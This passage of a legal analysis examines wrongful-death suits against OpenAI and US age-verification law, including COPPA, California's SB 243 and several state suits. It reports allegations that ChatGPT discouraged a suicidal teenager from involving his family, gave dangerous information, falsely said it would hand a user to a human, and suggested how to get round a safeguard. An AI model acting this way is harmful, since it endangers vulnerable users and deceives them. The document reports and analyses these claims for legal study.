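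Age checks could not serve as the safer design in the suits over adult users, such as Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His parents propose that ChatGPT refuse or end conversations about self-harm and respond more robustly to a crisis, according to McGuireWoods.

### Whether the jury may hear about later safeguards

OpenAI introduced age prediction after Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey died. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a precaution taken after an event to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. The rule encourages companies to fix dangers without fear that a jury will treat the fix as an admission of fault.

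In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would be unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one trial. The Raines could therefore use age prediction to support their strict liability claim that the design was defective, though the judge would normally tell jurors not to treat it as proof of negligence.

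Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service therefore also affects what evidence the families can use. If it is a service and only the negligence claims survive, the families generally could not use age prediction as evidence against OpenAI. They might still introduce it for another purpose, such as to rebut a claim by OpenAI that age checks were impossible.

Federal courts are stricter and also exclude later precautions as proof of a product defect. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg is suing in federal court, so it may be unable to use safety changes that plaintiffs in state court can show a jury.

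Age prediction was a safeguard already in place in Mathias Habib's case, so section 1151 would not exclude evidence of it. ChatGPT for Teens would count as a later measure because OpenAI launched it after his death.

### Failure to warn

For strict liability, a family must show that the risk was known, or that scientists could have known of it, when OpenAI supplied the model. It must also show that ordinary users would not have recognised the danger, that OpenAI did not warn them adequately, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the harm. For the negligence version of the claim, the family must show that a reasonably careful company would have given a warning.

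OpenAI admitted the risks of sycophancy in May 2025, the month after Adam died, so his parents need earlier evidence. The families of people who died that summer can cite the admission.

A plaintiff must also show that someone would have acted on a warning. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using Character.AI if she had known its dangers, and Conway found this sufficient for the claim to continue, according to Rinkerman. Mathias's father similarly said, "If my son knew that there was a risk ..." The San Francisco Focal reported.

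This argument is harder to make for an adult whose parents had no control over his account. Shamblin's parents allege that proper warnings would have made him more sceptical of ChatGPT and prompted people to help him, McGuireWoods reports. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to crisis resources and that he continued the conversations anyway. But a hotline referral does not warn users or their parents that ChatGPT itself might increase the risk of suicide.

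A ruling that ChatGPT is a service could complicate these claims as well. In *Social Media Cases*, Kuhl (2024) dismissed a claim for "non-product negligent failure to warn" but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite it.

### Negligence and the duty to protect a user

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. California law generally requires people to use reasonable care not to injure others, but they generally have no duty to rescue someone from a danger they did not create unless they have a special relationship with that person, such as a hospital has with its patient.

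OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors had counselled a 24-year-old man before his suicide, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot may seem even further from a therapist's role than a pastor.

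The precedent works best against complaints that OpenAI failed to help, such as the objection by Joshua Enneking's mother that the company alerted nobody when he described his plans. It is weaker against allegations that ChatGPT actively made the danger worse, because supplying dangerous information or discouraging a boy from talking to his mother is more than a failure to rescue. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy. If a court accepted that, they could argue that OpenAI had taken on some of a therapist's duties.

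### The law against aiding suicide

The Raines base their fifth claim partly on section 401 of the California Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Prosecutors enforce the criminal law, but plaintiffs can sometimes use a statute to help prove negligence, a method known as negligence per se. They must show that the defendant broke the statute and that this caused the harm. The harm must be of the kind the statute aims to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group it protects. The court then presumes the defendant was careless unless the defendant gives an adequate excuse.

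Section 401 was plainly meant to protect a person who died by suicide. The breach is harder to prove, because "deliberately" means more than carelessly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court required active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide.

A court would also have to decide whose intention counts. ChatGPT is not a person, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have read Adam's messages as he sent them. The plaintiffs therefore point to the company's earlier decisions. In their claim under this statute, Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep talking to suicidal users. They also say it gave their son a false message about handing him over to a human, McGuireWoods reports. Even if they prove both allegations, deciding to keep users talking does not clearly show an intention to encourage suicide.

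### Whether ChatGPT was a cause of death

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's Supreme Court adopted this wording for negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old who drowned on a trip with a friend's family. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims against OpenAI to depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

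A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not by themselves defeat his parents' claim. California law also holds a defendant responsible for the harm it does to an unusually vulnerable person, even if a healthier person would have been unaffected.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts still matter because a defendant is not liable if the same death would probably have happened without its conduct. OpenAI can use this history to argue that he might have died anyway. His parents can point to moments when he seemed to want someone to stop him and ChatGPT discouraged him from involving his family. Both sides would probably call psychiatrists to interpret the messages, and reasonable experts could disagree. The jury would have to decide whether he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded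 differently.

### When suicide breaks the chain of responsibility

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own independent act. Such an act can be a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under this rule, OpenAI could escape liability for a suicide even if its carelessness had contributed to it.

The leading California decision is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband before his suicide. The appeals court distinguished between careless and intentional wrongdoing. A careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness produced a mental state in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse, but not if the person understood what suicide was and could have resisted.

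This exception fits some of the cases against OpenAI better than others. Joseph Ceccanti's wife says ChatGPT caused him to have delusions and a psychotic episode. If she can prove that, she could readily argue that he lost control over his actions. Adam's conversations include planning, which OpenAI could cite as evidence that he understood what he was doing. But planning does not prove that someone can resist an impulse, and his age and worsening condition would also be relevant.

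Under *Tate*, plaintiffs face a lower bar when the wrongdoing was intentional. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whether or not the person could control the impulse. The Raines' switch from alleging recklessness to alleging intentional misconduct could therefore affect whether OpenAI is liable, as well as the size of the damages. But their evidence may not show the required intent. They allege that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules to keep people using ChatGPT, which is different from intending to distress them.

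A further exception covers defendants whose duty includes preventing suicide. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable for the suicide of a patient it had admitted after an earlier attempt. A hospital with a duty to guard against suicide should not be excused because the suicide happened. The families would need to persuade a court that OpenAI had a comparable duty, which *Nally* makes difficult.

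The families can also rely on foreseeability. In many California injury cases, a later act does not break the chain of causation if it was a reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. OpenAI wrote rules for how ChatGPT should answer suicidal users, so it can hardly claim that it never foresaw such conversations. It can still argue that foreseeing suicidal users is different from foreseeing that ChatGPT would contribute to a death. It is uncertain how a court would reconcile this approach with *Tate*, especially for strict liability.

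### Section 230

Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Facebook can use this defence when a user posts something harmful, because the user wrote the post.

To use Section 230 for ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to argue that the content came from someone else. ChatGPT composes new sentences, even though it learns from text that other people wrote and replies to what the user types. No outside author wrote the replies that Adam received. "Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output," law professor Ryan Calo wrote, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). National Law Review's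 *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also calls the defence highly unlikely to succeed. OpenAI would have a better argument if ChatGPT had merely quoted a harmful web page.

One early ruling supports the families. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains that in *Bouck*, a case about social media advertising, a court refused to dismiss claims based on the theory that a platform can become a creator of unlawful content through its generative AI tools.

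Social media plaintiffs have faced a harder version of this problem, because other users supply most of the platforms' content. Kuhl has let them challenge how companies design and run their services, as long as they do not try "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist", according to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. The families suing OpenAI may not need to separate design from content in this way.

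Other judges have applied Section 230 more broadly. In December 2025 Virginia DeMarchi, a federal magistrate judge in California, dismissed product liability and other claims against YouTube and TikTok over their systems for reporting harmful videos, and did not let the plaintiffs try again. King & Spalding (2025), which represented TikTok, reported that she had earlier signalled that Section 230 and the First Amendment probably barred many of the claims. The decision is of limited help to OpenAI because those plaintiffs objected to how the companies handled other people's videos.

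### The First Amendment

OpenAI may have a stronger defence in the First Amendment, which restricts courts as well as legislatures because damages can punish speech just as a fine can. Law professor Eric Goldman told the Daily Journal that whether it protects AI output was untested. If it does, he wrote, the conversations in *Raine* might be protected, just as a book about suicide is.

California has a related precedent in *McCollum v. CBS*, which concerned a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, including the song "Suicide Solution". The appeals court ruled for Osbourne and the record company, finding that the songs did not incite immediate suicide and that the defendants could not have foreseen the death. Character Technologies' lawyers cited the song when they asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

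Adam's case is harder to compare with *McCollum* because ChatGPT wrote to him individually, after he had described his state of mind and his plans, whereas a recorded song is the same for every listener. His parents could instead rely on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. The *McCollum* court distinguished *Weirum* partly because the station had urged listeners to act in real time, which is closer to what a chatbot does than a recorded song is.

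In *Garcia*, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida first decided that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which left the defendants room to make a better argument later in the case. They had compared the output to video games and social media, but she found that they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, "are speech".

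The type of speech could also matter. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a man who urged people he met online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a state may punish assisting suicide but struck down Minnesota's ban on encouraging or advising it. California's statute covers all three. By the same reasoning, allegations that ChatGPT gave practical help would give a family a stronger case than allegations that it expressed approval.

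### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI says that Adam misused ChatGPT and broke its terms. In California, misuse is a complete defence to product liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A maker must plan for foreseeable misuse, and among hundreds of millions of users it is hardly extraordinary for teenagers to ignore a rule about parental permission or for distressed people to write about suicide. OpenAI may do better with evidence that Adam knowingly bypassed a safeguard, although his parents say that ChatGPT itself suggested how to do it.

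OpenAI also relies on a clause stating that people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The clause gives the company weak protection when the user was a minor, because California generally lets people cancel contracts they made before turning 18, and if a minor dies, the heirs or the estate can do so. It could matter more in the suits over adults, who can sometimes give up the right to sue for ordinary negligence. But such an agreement does not excuse gross negligence or fraud, and California courts generally do not let makers use one to escape strict liability to consumers.

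### The user's own fault

OpenAI also blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress" (*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). In California, such fault normally reduces what a defendant pays but doesn't defeat the claim. The jury assigns each responsible person or company a percentage of the fault, in both negligence and strict liability cases.

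For example, suppose a jury valued the Raines' loss of their son's companionship at $10 million. If it found OpenAI 60% responsible, Adam 25% and other people 15%, OpenAI would owe $6 million. For financial losses, such as the support Adam would have given his parents, OpenAI might also have to pay the other people's share.

Jurors would compare Adam with a reasonably careful 16-year-old of similar knowledge and experience, and could also consider his mental state. Blaming him or his relatives is risky for OpenAI, because if the signs of distress were obvious to others, his parents can ask why they were not obvious to a company whose software received his messages every day.

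### What the *Garcia* ruling settled

Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 let most of Garcia's claims continue, including those against Google, which had employed Character Technologies' founders and supplied the company with computing services. She found it plausible that Google had contributed a component of the product and had knowingly assisted its distribution. Plaintiffs who are also suing OpenAI's partner Microsoft may cite that part of the ruling.

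She was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so she did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or had caused Sewell's death. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately.

No higher court reviewed her reasoning, because the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed "in principle" to settle several families' suits on undisclosed terms, and that the filings contained no admission of liability. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is poor evidence of what a jury would have decided.

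In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope" about the outcome, but he also considered the possibility that such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google

Social media plaintiffs have gotten further in court than anyone suing a chatbot maker. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Judge Kuhl refused to dismiss three cases about harm to young users and sent them to trial. One plaintiff, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. In her case, Kuhl (2026) again rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred the claims, noting that Meta was largely repeating arguments the judge had already ruled on.

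The jury found Meta and Google liable for harming K.G.M.'s mental health and awarded $6 million. In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

The verdict shows that a California jury can hold a technology company responsible for psychological harm to a young user, even after the judge has ruled that its platform is not a product. It gives less guidance on causation in a death case because K.G.M. survived, so the jury did not have to decide whether a suicide would relieve the company of responsibility.

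### How far these decisions bind a California court

OpenAI has won one early case about the content of ChatGPT's replies. In May 2025 it defeated a Georgia radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been sued for embezzlement, according to its lawyers, Gibson Dunn (2025). Defamation has its own requirements, so the result does not settle the families' claims about unsafe design.

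As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot maker is liable for a user's death. Schulman must follow the California Supreme Court and the published decisions of the state's appeals courts, including *Tate* and *McCollum* where they apply. He may find other rulings persuasive but need not follow them.

| Decision | Effect on Schulman |
|---|---|
| *Garcia* ruling, May 2025 | Persuasive only. A federal trial judge applied Florida law to the product claims. |
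| *Garcia* settlement, January 2026 | None. |
| Kuhl's rulings on social media | Persuasive only. She is a judge of the same rank in another county. |
| Verdict against Meta and Google, 2026 | None. It binds only the parties, although a published appeal decision could bind him. |
| DeMarchi's dismissal of the YouTube and TikTok case, December 2025 | Persuasive only. |
| OpenAI's defamation win in Georgia, May 2025 | Persuasive at most, and on a different kind of claim. |

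A Ninth Circuit decision may delay further guidance on Section 230. On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the court dismissed Meta's appeals against rulings that had denied it immunity. The court held that it had no jurisdiction to hear them at that stage, so it did not decide whether Section 230 protected Meta. Under this decision, OpenAI would probably have to wait for a final judgment in the Soelberg estate's federal case before appealing a ruling that denied it Section 230 protection. The decision does not control when OpenAI could appeal in the California proceeding, because it concerns appeals in federal courts.

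## Why it matters in law whether a company knows a user's age

A family can win a product liability or negligence case without proving that OpenAI knew the user's age, although such proof would help. Several other laws impose duties on a company only once it knows that a user is a child or a teenager. Two companies could offer the same chatbot to the same 12-year-old and have different duties if only one of them knew her age.

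### COPPA and children under 13

The main federal law on this question is COPPA, which protects the personal information of children under 13. It applies to online services directed to children, and to any other online service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the general public and bars children under 13, so COPPA would most likely apply to it under the actual-knowledge test.

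A company that COPPA covers must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects a child's information. It must make a reasonable effort, given the available technology, to ensure that a parent receives the notice and agrees. It must also let parents review the information and refuse further use of it, and keep the information secure. It may not make a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires.

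These duties concern data, so a company could follow all of them and still offer a chatbot that gives a child dangerous replies. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce COPPA, and parents cannot sue under it.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

COPPA does not require a general-audience service to investigate its users' ages. If a chatbot company asks new users for their year of birth and a girl's answer indicates that she is 11, the company must turn her away or contact a parent. If it had never asked, and nothing else had revealed her age, it could have collected her information without parental consent. The company therefore has a reason not to ask, because it may lose a user or have to pay to obtain consent. Bedoya criticised this kind of ignorance when he pointed out that some social media companies inferred only ages above 13.

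A company's knowledge is harder to determine with a chatbot. Under the FTC's guidance for businesses, a company may lack actual knowledge if a child mentions her age in a post and nobody at the company is aware of it. It may have that knowledge if it monitors posts or if a responsible employee sees hers. ChatGPT processes every message and can save a stated age for later conversations, as the Raines say it did with Adam's. Adam was too old for COPPA to apply, but ChatGPT could save an 11-year-old's age in the same way. A court might treat that record as OpenAI's knowledge, or it might require that someone at the company had seen it.

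### What the FTC has said about checking age

COPPA also created an obstacle for companies that wanted to check users' ages. A selfie is personal information, so a company that asks for one and learns that the user is 11 has already collected a child's data without consent. Ferguson objected in January 2025 that the FTC was amending its COPPA rule without adding an exception for age checks. At a workshop on 28 January 2026, the agency's leaders acknowledged this "chicken-versus-egg" dilemma, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026).

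On 25 February the FTC (2026) announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against certain services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age. Summaries by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit and the legal network GALA give the conditions. A company must:

- use the information only to check age, and delete it promptly afterwards;
- give clear notice of what it collects;
- keep the information secure and ensure that outside vendors protect it;
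- take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to give reasonably accurate results;
- comply with COPPA in every other respect.

The policy covers services for general and mixed audiences. Services aimed primarily at children under 13 should still assume their users are children, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. The FTC can withdraw the policy and plans to review the underlying rule, according to Willkie (2026), and it can still act in individual cases. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA regardless of the policy, according to McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*.

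OpenAI began rolling out age prediction five weeks before the FTC announced the policy. The policy seems to fit the selfie check that OpenAI offers to misclassified adults better than it fits age prediction. Age prediction uses account and behavioural data that OpenAI also collects to run ChatGPT, so OpenAI could hardly claim to collect all of it solely to determine age.

The policy makes checking ages less risky for a company but does not change its duties if it finds a child. Ferguson said at the workshop that age checks create no new duties under COPPA and can help companies identify when existing duties apply, Mondaq reported. A company that learns a user is 11 must still obtain parental consent or stop collecting her data, so under COPPA alone, not checking may still be cheaper.

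### California's companion chatbot law

COPPA protects children only until they turn 13. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, also protects older teenagers. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, and some video game characters and voice assistants.

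No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot under this definition, but the wording seems to favour including it. The definition depends on what a system is capable of, and the exclusion covers bots used "only" for the listed purposes. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations, writes in the first person and discusses people's personal lives. OpenAI can argue that it built a general assistant and that most people use it for work, study and information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about general-purpose systems, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims thinks the law may reach some chatbots that were not designed purely for social use.

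Some of the law's duties apply to users of all ages. An operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial.

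Three more duties apply if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor:

- It must tell the user that they are interacting with AI.
- At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

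The suicide protocol, the duty most relevant to the death suits, therefore protects a 40-year-old as well as a 15-year-old, and OpenAI could not avoid it by not knowing users' ages. The extra duties to known minors are modest. Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, so he might have seen about one reminder a day had the law been in force.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the damages could add up over repeated interactions. An operator that omitted a required reminder in 20 long conversations would owe at least $20,000 if a court counted each omission as a violation, even if the user had lost no money.

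Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey died before SB 243 took effect. Mathias Habib died afterwards, but he lived in Lebanon, and the law defines an operator as someone who makes a chatbot platform available to a user in California. His family would have to persuade a court that the law protects users abroad.

The legislature did not define "knows". ZwillGen calls this the law's "age determination problem". OpenAI could argue that the word means actual knowledge, as under COPPA, while a plaintiff could argue that it also covers what a company has deliberately avoided learning.

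### Later state and federal measures

State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, followed it with SB 300. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 300 makes the duties depend on "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor and strengthens the rules on sexual content. The committee presented the change as an expansion of SB 243, but requiring actual knowledge could also make it harder to sue a company that ignored strong hints of a user's age.

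The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed a later chatbot bill as premature and objected to how it would interact with the right to sue under SB 243, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Starting in January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as enacted in 2025, requires makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to send apps a signal giving the user's age range. The law treats an app developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of that range, even if the developer ignores it, so developers benefit much less from not asking users their age.

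New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. Both duties apply whatever the user's age, so a company cannot avoid them by failing to identify minors.

The bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee backed in April 2026 would keep minors off companion chatbots, so companies would need a way to tell who is a minor. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act the same month. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off notifications, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Ambrose had counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August.

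### An example: a stated age of 19 and a score under 18

Suppose a user told OpenAI that they were 19, but age prediction scores the account as probably belonging to someone under 18. Suppose also that 80 of every 100 accounts with this score belong to minors. OpenAI knows the score, but it does not know whether this user is one of the 80 minors or one of the 20 adults.

The score creates no duty under COPPA by itself, because a user under 18 is not necessarily under 13. If the user also wrote about starting sixth grade, when most American children are 11, OpenAI would have much stronger evidence that the user is under 13. A court would still have to decide whether the company "knew" something that only its software had processed.

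Under SB 243, a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI knows a user is a minor if it places the account in its teenage version because of the score. OpenAI could answer that it restricts doubtful accounts as a precaution. This answer has some merit, because companies would have a reason to take fewer precautions if each one counted as an admission of knowledge. But if a court fully accepted it, a company might never "know" a user's age without an identity document. OpenAI could avoid the dispute by giving every account in the teenage version the notices and protections that SB 243 requires. Showing the extra reminders to any adults among those users would not violate SB 243.

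| Law | What matters | Likely result for this account |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Actual knowledge that the user is under 13 | The score alone creates no duty. |
| SB 243, suicide protocol | Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot | If it is, the duty applies at any age. |
| SB 243, duties to minors | Whether OpenAI "knows" the user is under 18 | Unsettled. |
| Digital Age Assurance Act, from 2027 | The age signal from the user's device | OpenAI must generally accept the signal, unless it has clear and convincing information that the user's age is different. An 80% score might not be enough. |
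| Negligence | What a reasonably careful company would do | The score is evidence that OpenAI had reason to take extra care. |

If a selfie check indicates that the user is an adult, OpenAI has a good reason to stop treating the account as a minor's. Mistaking a minor for an adult is more dangerous. If the system classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, OpenAI can say that it did not know the user was a minor and so owed none of SB 243's extra duties. The family could still claim negligence by arguing that a careful company would have noticed.

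### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state wants a court order to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

Florida's *Complaint* alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", and that OpenAI asks paying users for their age without checking it. According to the complaint, tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. OpenAI allegedly collects personal data as soon as someone starts a conversation, even without an account, before the user or a parent has seen any terms. The state also objects that OpenAI does not require a child's account to be linked to a parent's, and that parents cannot obtain the information their child has given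 ChatGPT.

Florida brings no claim under COPPA itself, but one of its ten claims uses the alleged COPPA violations to show an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. Florida would therefore probably still have to prove actual knowledge. It argues that widespread reporting on children's use of ChatGPT gave OpenAI that knowledge. This argument is weak because knowing that some children use a service is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. Internal records showing that OpenAI had identified accounts as belonging to children and kept collecting their data would be much better evidence.

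Florida's other claims depend less on what OpenAI knew about individual users. The state objects to an OpenAI advertisement saying "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". If the statement is false, it could mislead a parent whether or not OpenAI knows the child's age. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a company acts willfully if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could therefore owe penalties without actual knowledge of anyone's age.

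The complaint does not discuss age prediction, which OpenAI had begun rolling out more than four months earlier. In response to the suit, OpenAI said it had built an age prediction tool and was "defaulting users whose age we are not confident into our more protective experience", KEYT reported. This weakens the allegation that the free version has no gatekeeping at all, at least for people with accounts. It does not address Florida's complaint about verification, because the tool estimates age without checking any evidence of it.

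OpenAI used the same defence less than two weeks later, after news that several states had subpoenaed it as part of an investigation. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it had built age prediction because "kids should be treated like kids". Whatever its original reason for introducing the system, by June 2026 OpenAI was citing it in response to state authorities.

### The suits by eight states

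On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the states shared lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Levy (2026) noted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

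According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that OpenAI gave a false impression of safety, partly by rating its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. A parent may rely on such a rating when deciding whether a child can install an app. OpenAI accepts users from 13, so it can hardly defend a rating by saying it did not know teenagers used ChatGPT. It could cite its help page, which warns about unsuitable material, but a parent who saw only the rating would have missed that warning.

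The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent or appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. Montana brings a claim under its own privacy law. Under this allegation, failing to check ages is wrong in itself, whereas COPPA imposes no general duty to investigate. The states may therefore do better if their own laws cover what a company should have known.

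OpenAI disagrees with the allegations. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and mentioned parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to younger users. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". With Florida's case, judges in nine states may now consider many of the same claims, and they could rule differently.

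### The class action over children's data

A day before the eight states sued, a mother in Hawaii filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. In a class action, a few people sue for many others with similar claims, if the judge agrees. *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* would cover everyone in the United States who, since November 2022, accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then gave it data.

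The daughter began using ChatGPT in February 2026, first for questions about dinner and homework. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that she later shared selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her brother had started in January and used it for schoolwork and relationship advice. The suit alleges that ChatGPT's memory, follow-up questions and mirroring of a user's style encouraged children to reveal more, and that OpenAI then used the information to build profiles and train its models.

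*OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the complaint also describes a child under 13 who told ChatGPT her age and kept using it. If the chat records confirm this, they would be better evidence of knowledge than the news reports Florida relies on. They would also raise the question of whether OpenAI knew what its chatbot had processed.

The plaintiffs do not need to settle whether OpenAI knew a user's age, because their main theory comes from contract law. Under OpenAI's terms, users under 18 need a parent's permission, but a child can create an account by giving a name, stating an age of at least 13 and clicking "Continue". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reported that the complaint relies on two California statutes. Under one, a minor's claim that a parent has agreed does not count as consent. The other bars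 minors from making contracts about personal property outside their immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that the terms were therefore void from the start, whatever age the child typed.

If a court agrees, not knowing a user's age would not protect OpenAI. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would still belong to the class. The arbitration clause in the terms, which sends disputes to a private process instead of a court, would also be void. But the theory is untested against an AI company, and a court may doubt that chat messages are the kind of property the statute covers.

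The plaintiffs want a share of OpenAI, or the cash value of that share, in proportion to how much text and other data each child supplied. They compare the company to someone who makes wine from stolen grapes and should have to pay for the wine. Measuring how much a single child's data added to OpenAI's value would be very hard. OpenAI called the suit "misguided" and pointed to its protections for younger users.

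### The case against age checks

A company that wants to identify minors usually has to check adults too. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues that governments should not require age checks for all users, because companies would have to collect more personal information. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights supports age checks but warned that smaller chatbot makers might be tempted to use sensitive data from documents and face images for advertising.

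Companies can reduce the risk by deleting the evidence immediately, which the FTC requires if they want its policy to protect them. With age prediction, most adults don't have to show a document. But it analyses how people use their accounts, which some adults may find just as intrusive, especially if they discuss an illness or an abusive partner with ChatGPT.

Ambrose proposes that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. The device would then signal to apps that the user is under age, and adults would not have to prove their age. But a teenager whose parents never marked the device, or who borrowed another one, would look like an adult.

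Age checks can also restrict speech. Some adults will lose access by mistake, and others will avoid a service that asks who they are. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify ages, because states may keep such material from minors. That decision gives less support to a law requiring age checks for a general chatbot, because teenagers may lawfully read most of its answers. Minors also have speech rights, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. These decisions restrict what governments can require. OpenAI could cite them against the court-ordered age verification that the Raines want, but they do not prevent the company from checking ages voluntarily.

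The remaining objection is that teenagers could lose a useful tool. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using such products. OpenAI has argued that lawsuits and criticism could push teenagers towards AI services with fewer protections, Maxwell reported.

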